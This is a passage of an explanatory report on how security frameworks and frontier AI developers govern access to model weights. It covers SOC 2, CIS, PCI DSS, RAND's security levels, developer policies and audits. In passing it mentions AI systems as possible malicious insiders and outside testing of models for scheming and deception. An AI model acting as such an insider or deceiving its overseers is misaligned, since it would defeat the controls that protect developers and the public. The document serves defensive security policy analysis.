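The AICPA has also worked on AI outside the criteria, launching an assurance certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in October. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, describes it as a review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains that it combines SOC 2 with a separate standard called AIUC-1. The certification may help a business decide whether to trust an AI agent,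 but that is a separate question from how many of the developer's employees can copy the model.

Anyone who wants the new SOC 2 criteria to cover access to weights has until 15 January 2027 to comment on the draft. If the AICPA approves it, the criteria will apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027, although companies can adopt them sooner. A company that waits until then and chooses a twelve-month examination might not have a report under the new criteria until early 2029.

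## How CIS Controls and PCI DSS set fixed rules for administrator accounts

A company that follows ISO 27001 or passes a SOC 2 examination can decide how often to check the engineer's rights. The CIS Controls and PCI DSS mostly set that interval. They also have specific rules on separate administrator accounts, shared passwords and unused accounts, so an outsider can learn more from them about what a compliant company does. But most of their numbers limit the time between checks on her access, and they limit how long access lasts only in a few special cases.

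### The case for a fixed number

An assessor can check whether a company reviewed access every six months by comparing the dates of its reviews. If the reviews took place on 3 March and 3 October, they were 214 days apart, and the company missed its deadline regardless of how it scored its own risks. But an auditor who thinks a company has underestimated the chance of an insider copying its model weights has to dispute an estimate for which nobody has good data.

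A number also makes companies easier to compare. If two suppliers both meet a six-month rule, a customer knows roughly the longest either should go between access reviews, without reading their policies. Suppliers that review access "periodically" could differ by a factor of ten in how often they do it.

Fixed rules also help inside the company. A junior security analyst who wants to remove a director's administrator rights is in a weak position if the director can ask for a new risk assessment. With a fixed rule, the analyst has an easier case to make, because the review has a set due date and the director is on the list of people to be reviewed.

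The best argument for fixed rules is probably that banks and cardholders bear some of the loss when criminals steal card numbers from a shop. A shop that considered only its own losses would therefore spend too little on preventing theft. This gives the card brands good reason to set the rules themselves, and they can enforce them through contracts. Much of the harm from stolen model weights would also fall on outsiders, so the argument applies at least as strongly to AI companies.

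The numbers are somewhat arbitrary. CIS asks companies to disable unused accounts after 45 days and PCI DSS allows 90, and neither rule comes with evidence for its figure. A company can also treat the maximum as a target and review its most sensitive access every 183 days when it should do so every week. People who write rules tend to put numbers on whatever is easy to count, and it's much easier to count the days since the last review than to decide whether a storage engineer needs to read every file.

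### The CIS safeguards for administrators

Version 8.1 of the CIS Controls is still current in December 2026. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) builds on it, and CIS's *Press Release* list has no announcement of a successor up to mid-October.

CIS divides its 18 Controls into 153 smaller actions called safeguards, according to Presidio's *Unpacking the CIS 20 Now the 18*. Few organisations could do all of them at once, so CIS sorts them into three implementation groups. MOREnet's *CIS Critical Controls Version 8.1* traces the groups to version 7.1 and describes the first, IG1, as essential and basic. IG2 adds more safeguards to those in IG1, and IG3 contains all 153.

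Each organisation picks its own implementation group (IG) based on its size, resources and risks, so the choice still depends partly on the judgement that fixed rules are supposed to remove. An AI company with valuable model weights clearly belongs in IG3, but it could follow only IG1 and still truthfully tell customers that it uses the CIS Controls.

Controls 5 and 6 cover accounts and access. CIS puts nine of their 14 safeguards in IG1, adds four in IG2 and leaves one for IG3. These six matter most for administrators:

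| Safeguard | What the company has to do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Keep an inventory of user, administrator and service accounts, and check at least quarterly that every active account is authorised | IG1 |
| 5.3 | Delete or disable accounts after 45 days without use, where the system supports this | IG1 |
| 5.4 | Restrict administrator rights to dedicated accounts, and use ordinary accounts for email and browsing | IG1 |
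| 5.5 | Keep an inventory of service accounts with an owner, a purpose and a review date, and check at least quarterly that they are authorised | IG2 |
| 6.5 | Require multi-factor authentication for administrative accounts, where the system supports this | IG1 |
| 6.8 | Document the rights each role needs, and check at least yearly that all privileges are authorised | IG3 |

The engineer would notice safeguard 5.4 first, because she would have one account for email and another for repairing the storage. A malicious email attachment she opened would then run without her administrator rights. Multi-factor authentication requires both a password and a second proof of identity, such as a security key, so a stolen password is much less useful. Both rules protect her account from outsiders, but neither makes it harder for her to copy the weights herself.

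Separate accounts also make the 45-day rule more useful. If administrators used one account for everything, they would log in every morning and the account would never become dormant. A dedicated account becomes dormant when its owner stops doing administrative work. If fifteen of a company's forty administrators hadn't used their dedicated accounts for two months, the company would have to disable those accounts, leaving fewer people able to copy the weights. The engineer, who logs in twice a month, would keep hers, as would anyone else who remembered to log in every six weeks.

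The quarterly check in safeguard 5.1 covers whether each account should exist, while the yearly check in 6.8 covers what each account can do. When the engineer's colleague moved to sales, safeguard 6.2 required the company to revoke his old access immediately, but somebody may have forgotten. If he still has a dedicated administrator account, the next quarterly check should catch it, because nobody in sales needs one. If his ordinary account has the old rights, he could keep them until the yearly check, because the account itself is still authorised. In a company that follows only IG1 or IG2, neither Control 5 nor Control 6 requires a scheduled review of his privileges.

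CIS is stricter about service accounts than the other three frameworks because it requires a quarterly review, while they don't fix an interval. A quarterly inventory would at least show which accounts load the model weights onto servers and which department is responsible for each one.

AI agents are harder to fit into a quarterly list. CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* points out that agents can start sub-agents, and a sub-agent could appear, read something and disappear between two checks. The guide therefore calls for limits on each agent's privileges, access controls on every use of a tool, and a human in the loop for high-impact actions. Copying a model's weights would presumably count as a high-impact action, so an agent might need a person's approval to copy files that the engineer can copy alone.

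### What earns a pass on safeguard 6.8

CIS also publishes a specification for measuring whether a company has met each safeguard. For safeguard 6.8, which covers role-based access, the measurement requires only a description of the company's process, its inventory of accounts and the date of its last review.

The assessor checks whether the company has a process for assigning access by role. The assessor then goes through the inventory, counts the accounts that have a role and the accounts that don't, and works out how many months have passed since the last review. A company with no process fails, and so does one whose last review was more than twelve months ago. In either case, the other measures don't apply. (The page has an apparent typing error that gives the same value to having a process and not having one.)

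This is easy to check, and two assessors should reach the same result. But suppose a company has given forty people standing access through a role called "weight storage administrator". It should do very well, because it has a process, a role for every account and a review from eleven months ago. Another company that has only three administrators and removes their rights after four hours fails because it last reviewed its roles thirteen months ago.

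The specification doesn't measure how many people have a role, how much the role lets them do or how long their rights stay active. An assessor could find all of this in the company's records, but none of it affects the score. Fixed rules usually have this weakness, and it is quite severe here because the number of people who can reach the weights is arguably the first thing a customer would want to know.

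### When administrators had a Control of their own

Version 7.1 of the CIS Controls gave administrators more prominence. Its Control 4 was called "Controlled Use of Administrative Privileges", and CIS justified it by describing two common attacks. In one, an attacker tricks someone logged in as an administrator into opening a malicious file or website, then takes over the whole machine. In the other, the attacker guesses or cracks an administrator's password. CIS added that attackers have more accounts to try when companies distribute administrator rights "loosely and widely".

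Both attacks start with an outsider, which helps explain what the Control covered. Its nine parts included an inventory of administrator accounts, dedicated accounts, multi-factor authentication and dedicated workstations. None covered how long an administrator's rights should last.

CIS reorganised the Controls by activity in version 8, which CIS (2021) says reduced the number of Controls and safeguards. Most of the old Control 4 remains. For example, the inventory is now in 5.1 and the rule on dedicated accounts is in 5.4. The rule on workstations became safeguard 12.8, which applies only in IG3 and requires companies to do administrative work on separate computing resources without internet access. This rule could be one of the more valuable ones for protecting model weights, since an engineer who copies files to a machine with no internet connection still has to get them out of the building.

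Under the old Control, companies had to log and alert on changes to the membership of administrator groups and on failed logins to administrator accounts. In version 8.1, the Controls on accounts, access and logs have no equivalent safeguard for either. From IG2 upwards, companies have to review their logs at least weekly for anything abnormal, which may catch the same events more slowly.

Losing the alert on group membership weakens security. If somebody had quietly added a forty-first person to the group that can read the weights, the security team would have learned of it the same day under the old rule. With a quarterly inventory, they might not find out for three months, by which time the person could have copied the files and left the group.

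### Reviews under PCI DSS

Version 4.0.1 of PCI DSS is also still current. The PCI Security Standards Council's (PCI SSC) *Request for Comments* invited feedback on it in June 2026. In November, *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Understanding PCI DSS Third-Party Service Providers* (Malone, 2026) announced more guidance on the existing standard.

PCI DSS Requirement 7.2.4 makes companies review all user accounts and their privileges at least once every six months, including suppliers' accounts. They must check that each person's access still suits their job and correct any that is inappropriate. Management must then acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. The rule began as a recommended practice and became compulsory on 31 March 2025. PCI SSC (2024) kept that date when it published version 4.0.1.

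The PCI Security Standards Council defines "every six months" as at least once every 180 to 184 days, or on the same day of each sixth month. A company that reviews access late doesn't automatically fail if it already had a process for noticing missed deadlines, followed it, worked out what went wrong and did the review as soon as possible. A company facing the rule for the first time only has to show one review from the latest six months and a procedure for continuing the reviews, so its first assessment can leave half the year unexamined.

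| What the rule covers | CIS Controls v8.1 | PCI DSS v4.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that user accounts are still authorised | At least quarterly | At least every six months |
| Checking users' privileges | At least yearly, in IG3 only | At least every six months |
| Checking service accounts | At least quarterly | At an interval the company sets through a risk analysis |
| Disabling unused accounts | After 45 days | Within 90 days |

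A PCI DSS review is better than a CIS review at catching the colleague in sales if his ordinary account kept its old rights, because the reviewer must check his privileges as well as his account, and must do so more than once a year. The engineer still passes every review. Her job is to repair the storage, and the reviewer checks only whether her access fits her job, not whether she needs it that week.

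Under Requirement 7.2.3, authorised staff must also approve each privilege, and the assessor compares people's actual rights with the documented approvals. A second person therefore signs off on the engineer's access when it begins, but this approval doesn't expire.

PCI DSS sets few fixed numbers for service accounts. Requirement 7.2.5 limits each account to the least access that the system needs to work, so an account that loads files onto a server shouldn't also be able to change permissions. Requirement 7.2.5.1 requires reviews "periodically", at an interval that the company chooses through a risk analysis. The company has to show that its interval is frequent enough to be effective, which is harder than writing "yearly" in a policy. This is close to the ISO 27001 approach, and the Council chose it for accounts that it describes in its guidance as riskier than ordinary users' accounts.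 The guidance suggests restricting the hours when a service account works and the computers it works on, but companies don't have to do either.

PCI DSS Requirement 7.2.6 allows only the responsible administrators to query databases of stored card data directly. Other users must go through an application that limits what they can see and do. An AI company could divide access to model weights the same way, with researchers querying a model through software and only a few administrators able to open the files. This would remove file access for the many people who need to use the model but have no reason to hold a copy. Requirement 7.2.6 doesn't limit how many administrators can have direct access or how long they can keep it.

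The 90-day rule in Requirement 8.2.6 is weaker than the CIS version because it allows twice as much inactivity and counts any use of the account as activity. If the engineer's employer gives her a single account for email and storage repairs, she could go a year without touching the storage and her email use would still keep the account active.

### Time limits for shared, service and outside accounts

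PCI DSS does require temporary access in three situations. The clearest case is Requirement 8.2.7, which covers accounts that third parties use to support or maintain systems remotely. The company must enable these accounts only while somebody needs them, disable them when they are not in use, and monitor them for unexpected activity. The Council reasons that permanent outside access gives attackers an entry point that is always available. For suppliers that need access around the clock, it recommends that companies document, justify and monitor the access and tie it to specific service reasons.

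PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 covers shared accounts, where several people know the same password. The company must prevent their use outside exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency "break the glass" login as a last resort, and may allow it only for as long as the exception lasts. The company must also document the business reason, get explicit approval from management, confirm who is logging in, and be able to trace every action to that person.

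Requirement 8.6.1 applies the same conditions when a person logs in through a service account. Without this rule, an engineer who has lost her own right to read the weights could still reach them if she knew the password of the account that loads them onto servers. Under 8.6.1, she would need an exceptional reason and management's approval, and her access would have to end when the exception did. Requirement 8.6.2 also forbids developers to leave the passwords for such accounts in scripts or source code, where anyone who can read the code could find them.

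The rules for shared and service accounts exist mainly to make actions traceable. If six people share a password, the log shows that a file was copied but not who copied it. An individual named account avoids this problem, which is probably why the Council felt less need to limit how long an employee can use one.

In Requirement 7.2.2, PCI DSS requires only that access match the person's job and give the least privilege necessary to do it. In its guidance on the requirement, the PCI Security Standards Council says companies "may wish to consider" temporary elevation for named administrators.

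PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.8 also makes users prove their identity again after a session has been idle for more than 15 minutes. This stops a passer-by from using an engineer's unlocked computer. The engineer has all the same rights when she logs back in, though the rule is easy to misread as a time limit on those rights.

### Two people for one key

PCI DSS's strictest limit on what one person can do alone concerns encryption keys. Companies must make stored card numbers unreadable, usually by encrypting them, and anyone with both the key and the encrypted files can read the numbers. When staff manage an unencrypted (cleartext) key by hand, Requirement 3.7.6 requires the company to use both split knowledge and dual control.

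Split knowledge means that two or more people each hold a component of a cryptographic key, and no component reveals anything about the others or the whole key. Dual control means that at least two people must authenticate before anyone can use the key or perform a task such as loading it into a machine. None of them may have access to another's password or token. Together, these rules are a strong form of multi-party authorisation because a second person must take part each time.

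Cutting a key in half doesn't satisfy the rule, because someone with half of a 128-bit key needs at most 2^64 guesses to find the whole key, instead of 2^128. The Council gives Shamir's scheme as an example of a better method. In a two-of-three version, the key is the point where a secret straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each of three custodians gets a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. With only one point, every possible key is still equally likely, because the scheme uses arithmetic on a finite set of numbers.

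The guidance also covers people who change jobs. A custodian who once held component A should never receive component B or C, because she may remember A and could rebuild the key by herself. An ordinary access review wouldn't catch this, since the records would show her holding only one component at a time.

The second person should also be human. PCI SSC's *AI Principles* advises companies not to make AI systems key custodians or let them give management-level approvals, on the grounds that AI systems can't accept responsibility. It recommends giving each AI system its own limited, revocable credentials and treating it as a possible malicious insider when planning for attacks. This is guidance and adds nothing to what assessors test, but a company that follows it can't use an AI system in place of a second engineer.

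An AI company could encrypt its weights and require two people to handle the key. This would help if a thief took the disks. It would protect less against the engineer, who would never need to see the key because storage systems commonly decrypt files automatically for anyone with permission to read them. The rule also doesn't apply when software manages the keys and no person handles them in cleartext, which is how the servers that run a model would normally work.

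The engineer falls outside all of these rules, even if her storage held card numbers. She is an employee, so the limit on third parties' remote access doesn't cover her. She logs in under her own name, so the limits on shared and service accounts don't cover her either. She repairs storage and doesn't handle cleartext keys, so she can work alone. PCI DSS doesn't apply its time limits or its two-person rule to a company's own administrators in general.

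If a company outsourced an administrator's job to a firm whose staff connected remotely to the same card data, PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.7 would require the company to disable their accounts between repairs. The requirement doesn't apply to employees, which can look odd because the outside staff would have the same task and could read the same files.

This is reasonably defensible because a company can interview, train and dismiss its own staff, and it wants somebody to be able to log in at once when payments stop working at 3 a.m. Named accounts also leave a record of who did what, and a bank can cancel stolen cards. The defence is weaker for an AI model's weights, because a stolen copy cannot be cancelled.

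### Choosing a different way to comply

PCI DSS also lets companies replace many of its fixed rules with their own controls. Most requirements come with a stated objective, and under the customized approach a company can design its own control to meet it. The ordinary route is the defined approach, which uses the Council's own rules and tests.

The objective for the six-monthly access review is that management periodically verifies that people's privileges are correct and fixes any that aren't. Because the objective requires only periodic checks and sets no six-month interval, a company could propose reviewing access once a year.

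The company would have trouble persuading a careful assessor to accept a yearly review, though. The Council expects a customized control to give at least as much security as the original rule. A yearly review alone is less secure than a six-monthly one, so the company would need to add another safeguard. It also has to analyse the risk, document the control, test it, keep monitoring it and hand over the evidence. The assessor then has to design tests for that control, and an assessor who helped to create it can't assess it.

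Temporary elevation could be that addition. Suppose the engineer's employer has software that removes all administrator rights after four hours and requires a manager to approve each new request. She asks for access twice a month, so the company could argue that management already checks it twenty-four times a year and that a six-monthly review of the access list would add little. This is a good argument about her active rights, but an assessor should still ask who is allowed to make requests, because the colleague in sales might be.

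The customized approach therefore allows some of the flexibility of ISO 27001, including the risk analysis that a fixed number was supposed to replace. Unlike ISO 27001, it gives the company a specific rule to match and requires proof that the company has matched it. A statement that a company complies still doesn't necessarily mean that it followed every interval in the standard.

Companies sometimes confuse the customized approach with compensating controls, which belong to the defined approach. Compensating controls are for a company that can't meet a rule because of a legitimate technical or business constraint, such as an old system that can't disable accounts automatically. The customized approach is for a company that could meet the rule but prefers another way. PCI SSC published guidance on both in June 2026 because people often misunderstand them. It noted that a company can use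 compensating controls for some systems and the customized approach for others, even under the same requirement.

The Council intends the customized approach for organisations with mature risk management, such as those with a dedicated risk department. Companies that complete a self-assessment questionnaire aren't eligible, though they can choose a full assessment by a qualified assessor instead. The card brands and banks that run compliance programmes can add their own restrictions.

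### Only where the card data is

All these rules apply to systems, people and processes that handle payment card data, and to others that could affect the security of that data. An AI company that takes card payments from subscribers needs such systems, but it doesn't need to keep its model weights on them.

The boundary depends partly on how the company builds its network. If nothing separates the payment systems from the rest, the whole network is in scope, including the engineer's account. Her employer would then have to review her access every six months, although the purpose would be to protect subscribers' card numbers. The Council strongly recommends isolating the payment systems, which makes an assessment cheaper and the card data safer. To leave a system out of scope, the company has to isolate it so well that an attacker who controlled it couldn't affect the security of the card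 data. The assessor has to verify this.

Properly isolating model weights has the side effect of removing their storage from the assessment. An assessor can then find the company fully compliant without checking any account that can read the weights.

PCI DSS may still cover a few of the relevant people by accident. It applies to the servers that control access to payment systems, and many companies use one central login system for everything. An administrator of that login system would therefore have his access reviewed every six months, and he may also be able to add himself to the group that can read the weights. The review would not cover the engineer whose only job is to look after the weights.

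## The case for access rules written for model weights

PCI DSS protects a known target for thieves, payment card data, so it can set a rule as specific as requiring two people to handle an unencrypted key. None of the four frameworks has an equivalent requirement that names model weights. Some security researchers think weights need one, and they doubt that a company following a general framework will arrive at the right rule on its own.

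### Why they think general frameworks fall short

Much of the argument comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights.

RAND observes that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and now guide each organisation to define its own requirements. It cites the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute, but the point applies equally to ISO 27001. Two companies can follow such a framework and reach "wildly different conceptions" of how much security they need. RAND finds this reasonable when each company mainly risks its own money, but worries more when the public shares the risk.

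Strict access rules are also easier to write for weights than for most information. The weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with a model never need to read the full files, so a rule against reading them would interrupt fairly few people. A model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, is harder to restrict because many people need to know it and it is small enough for an engineer to remember. A general framework can't assume that few people need to read the information it protects, because it also has to cover patient records and source code, which staff read all day.

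Advocates also want companies to state which attackers they could stop. A policymaker can't tell from an ISO 27001 certification whether a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee could get the weights.

RAND accepts that a company given detailed rules may work through the list and neglect its own weak points. It calls its recommendations a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard, so a company can't get a RAND certificate.

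### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that a system could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | What RAND recommends on access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Give people the least access they need, require multi-factor authentication and keep an access log |
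| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Limit access to relevant employees, require hardware security keys and record every sensitive interaction |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Prevent even authorised users from reading the weights directly, reduce the number of people with access, and have several people approve each full copy |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Use hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and occasionally test employees' integrity |
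| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, except in production, and supervise everyone with physical access |

At SL2, an AI company's forty administrators could all keep standing access. RAND allows the whole relevant development team to have access, although it wants the security team to remove unnecessary permissions frequently. An administrator would have to use her hardware key for every sensitive action, or at least whenever about a minute had passed since she last used it, but she could still copy the files. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model but warns that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

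Multi-party authorisation first appears at SL3. Before a company copies the full weights to a new data centre, several people must approve that particular copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. They also agree in advance how many copies to allow. The approvers don't have to take part in the copying, but the company must monitor and record it.

RAND doesn't set a maximum number of people with access to model weights, because its experts disagreed sharply about one. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company drastically cuts that number, for example to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND instead proposes limiting what each person can do with their access, so that the number matters less.

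### Using a model without reading its files

RAND's SL3 is stricter than temporary elevation because it rules out direct read access at any time, even for authorised users. Temporary elevation still lets an administrator copy the weights while the access lasts.

People would work with the weights only through software that the security team has approved. Most users need only a program that accepts text and returns the model's answer. Researchers who train the model further need more access, but they can send data through the model without seeing the weights. The security team also has to look for less obvious leaks, such as a program that returns one weight per request, which somebody could run a trillion times to collect the weights.

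A company could also let researchers run any code on a secure server that limits how much data comes out. RAND suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each approved researcher and a cap of perhaps fifty accounts. A compressed or partial copy of a model can still be useful, so RAND advises companies to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. A two-terabyte model would then count as 200 gigabytes. One researcher would need almost 17 years to take that much out, but all fifty together could do it in four months.

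Those fifty quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year. RAND also gives the example of limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights' size a year, which is 20 gigabytes for this model. To stay within that limit, a company would need much smaller quotas or far fewer accounts. The experts also disagreed about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful, while others said they don't work and would severely disrupt legitimate research.

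For work that needs complete freedom, RAND suggests an isolated computer in a room where nobody can carry electronic storage in or out. This is more expensive and harder to provide for a large team.

The engineer would have to change how she works. She sometimes reads the files to find out why one won't load. RAND admits that many current workflows, including popular debugging software, give people full access to the weights. Her employer could build a tool that reports the fault without showing her the contents, or send her to the isolated room. Either would take more work than adding an expiry time to her account, but it would also close the gap that an expiry time leaves.

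RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends its approach from weights to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, with 44 attack methods and five more security levels. This knowledge can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so file permissions protect it less well than they protect weights. RAND thinks most leading developers may already follow many of the practices at the lower levels. The 2024 levels for weights remain in use, and Anthropic's July 2026 policy refers to SL4.

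### What developers have promised

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommended that nobody have persistent access to the most important systems. Instead, people would ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic noted that major technology companies already worked this way and argued that AI companies with fewer resources could too.

In October 2024, Anthropic described how it planned to restrict access to model weights under ASL-3, its standard for more dangerous models. It would remove persistent, high-privilege access by requiring multi-party authorisation and code review. Anyone who needed access would have to use a hardware key, give a justification and get an employee's approval. They would then get temporary access with the fewest permissions possible. The plan covers the engineer's account better than any requirement in the four frameworks, but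 Anthropic called it non-binding.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025, it aimed two-party authorisation and its other security measures at non-state attackers. The same month, it narrowed the range of insiders it promised to protect against. Earlier versions of the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

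Under the definitions quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, this left in scope only the employees who couldn't reach the systems that process weights. Two-party authorisation may still make theft harder for those who could, since they are most likely to need a second person's approval, but an outsider couldn't hold Anthropic to stopping them.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections but says the details may change. It could presumably replace the second approver with another control it considered equally strong.

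Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further than its own commitments. For AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, along with controls or monitoring that limit the ability of even a company's chief executive and most privileged technical staff to get around the rules on using its models. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations alone, because a careful developer could fall behind while less careful ones set the pace.

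Its own plan for AI that powerful includes keeping central logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. The search might detect an engineer copying a model, but someone would have to act before the files left the company.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers don't assess "substantive outcomes", so they could confirm that Anthropic published every report on time without judging whether too many people can access the weights.

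In July 2026, Anthropic wrote on its Transparency Hub that two-party controls protect its models, with access checks for each user. This is evidence that the company still uses such controls, but the statement is in a short passage on external testing that doesn't cover how long access lasts or whether the second person has to take part.

OpenAI similarly requires several people to approve access to unreleased weights, but approval alone doesn't limit how long the access lasts. Weight security is a common subject in the safety policies of twelve developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

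Outsiders may struggle to check any of these promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell when they have broken a promise. The scores measure written commitments, not actual security, and predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

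Some of these documents now have legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Anthropic publishes a separate framework to comply with the law, which covers how it protects model weights. The law makes a precise promise more valuable to the public but riskier for the company, which may prefer a vague one such as "appropriate access controls".

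According to *AI Act Documents*, the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice gives developers of the most advanced models one way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares companies' safety measures, covers weight protection and insider threats as separate subjects.

### A different kind of audit

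A rule for weights also needs someone to check that it is followed. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports strengthen confidence in particular technical claims. They found little evidence that outside checks cover controls across a whole AI company.

Mitch and colleagues studied seven existing security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and then proposed three regimes for AI. They also describe a fourth option, in which companies regulate themselves while cooperating with the government.

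| Approach | Who would run it | How they would check | What happens if a company fails | Expected security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | A new institute in the US Department of Commerce | Inspections, audits and government penetration tests | Penalties or suspended operations | High |
| Federal procurement | An extension of the government's existing programme for authorising cloud services | Outside assessors and regular scans | The company loses its authorisation for federal use | Medium |
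| Industry certification | A consortium that could include outside experts | Outside assessors and regular scans | The company loses its certificate, and the public finds out | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation | Each company, with government help | No formal compliance checks | Customers and investors may react | Low |

The government version would cover every developer of high-risk models, whether or not it wanted to take part. Procurement rules would reach only companies that want federal contracts, and some of those might not apply if the rules were too strict. An industry consortium would have a similar problem, since it may weaken its standards to attract members. But the people writing its rules would know how developers work, and companies may follow rules more sincerely if they helped write them.

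Self-regulation could still help with insiders at the hiring stage. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI companies more access to the government's personnel vetting programmes, which might identify risky administrators.

None of these institutional designs alone determines how long the engineer's access should last. Someone still has to write the detailed standards, and Mitch and colleagues expect the government version to draw on NIST standards that may not exist yet. A new inspectorate with a vague access rule could ask much the same questions as an ISO 27001 auditor, though with stronger penalties.

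Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine the whole company, including its information security and the AI systems it uses only internally. An auditor who examined only the public chatbot could miss the storage system where the engineer works.

The four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure how much confidence an audit justifies. RAND's levels measure how strong an attacker a company can stop, so a company could have weak security and a very reliable audit that confirms it.

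AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, such as keeping a group of administrators off the official list.

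These auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. Unlike in SOC 2, they could also choose their own criteria. An auditor who thought standing access to weights was bad practice could test for it even if the company had never promised to end it. But companies could dispute what counted as best practice until the industry agreed on it.

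Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, and automated monitoring for parts of a system that change quickly. If a company gave many more people access to its weights, this monitoring could invalidate an earlier finding about access within days rather than at the next annual visit.

### What outside testers look at now

AI companies already let outsiders test their models. Anthropic has worked with METR, an independent research organisation, and with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR tests for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and deception, and Irregular for skill at cyberattacks. These tests examine what a model can do, which requires different skills from checking who can copy it.

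Developers typically share private information with outside assessors under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A company that didn't want assessors to examine its administrators' access could therefore leave it out of the contract.

Assessors who worked closely with a company's staff could learn things a yearly auditor would miss, such as whether engineers routinely approve each other's requests without reading them. But giving assessors access doesn't itself limit what administrators can do.

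The government standards that Mitch and colleagues outline would give companies less say over what outsiders check. They would require developers to file quarterly risk reports and would protect whistleblowers, so an engineer who knew that her colleagues approved every access request without reading it could tell the inspectors.

### Could companies just add the rule themselves?

A company can end standing access to its weights without a new compliance regime. It can put a four-hour limit on access in its SOC 2 control list, or include RAND's SL3 measures in its ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability. Its existing auditors can then check whether it complies.

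The two approaches are already combined in practice. Anthropic's 2024 plan paired temporary access to weights with a risk council that would follow an approach aligned with ISO 27001. Gomez and colleagues also think ordinary IT and security auditing skills transfer well to checking the systems around a model. A new inspectorate might spend years recruiting people for this work, which existing firms could start within a month.

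Rules written for weights could also become outdated. Anthropic opposes federal legislation that would "lock in specific technical approaches", and RAND expects its own recommendations to need corrections. For example, if lawmakers required a human to approve every use of the weights, developers might have trouble restarting the servers that answer users' questions.

This reply is good for a company that wants the rule but much weaker for one that doesn't, because a company that can add a control can also leave it out or remove it later. Anthropic narrowed its promise about insiders by changing a footnote, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Since outsiders would suffer much of the harm from a theft, they have a reasonable claim to a minimum standard that the company can't change alone.

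That minimum doesn't require a new audit. A government buyer could demand that no one be able to copy the weights alone, let the company decide how to achieve this, and accept a SOC 2 report in which the auditor tested it. The company could keep its existing auditor, but it could no longer choose to accept the risk instead of meeting the requirement. This seems better than fixing a four-hour window in law, though it still wouldn't cover developers that don't sell to the government.

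### How much to disclose

More detailed audits could also help thieves. RAND notes that spies often begin by identifying people with access who might be open to influence. They can pretend to represent somebody else, so an employee may help a foreign government while believing he is helping a cause he supports. A published list of the forty administrators would save such a spy a lot of work, as would a description of which alerts the company uses and how much data someone can copy before triggering one.

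This is a good reason to keep names, software settings and alert thresholds private, but a poor one for hiding whether anyone has standing access, roughly how many people can read the weights, or whether copying them requires two people. An attacker gains little from learning that he would have to corrupt two employees instead of one, and he might give up. A company where forty people can copy the weights at any hour has more to hide, but the public also has a stronger interest in knowing about it.

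Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while publishing a summary. The auditors still have to see the sensitive details, and Gomez and colleagues warn that deeper technical access increases the security risk. Their options for reducing that risk include secure rooms and limits on the duration and volume of access, so auditors checking an engineer's temporary access might also have to request temporary access themselves.

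## Whether any of the four frameworks forbids permanent administrator access

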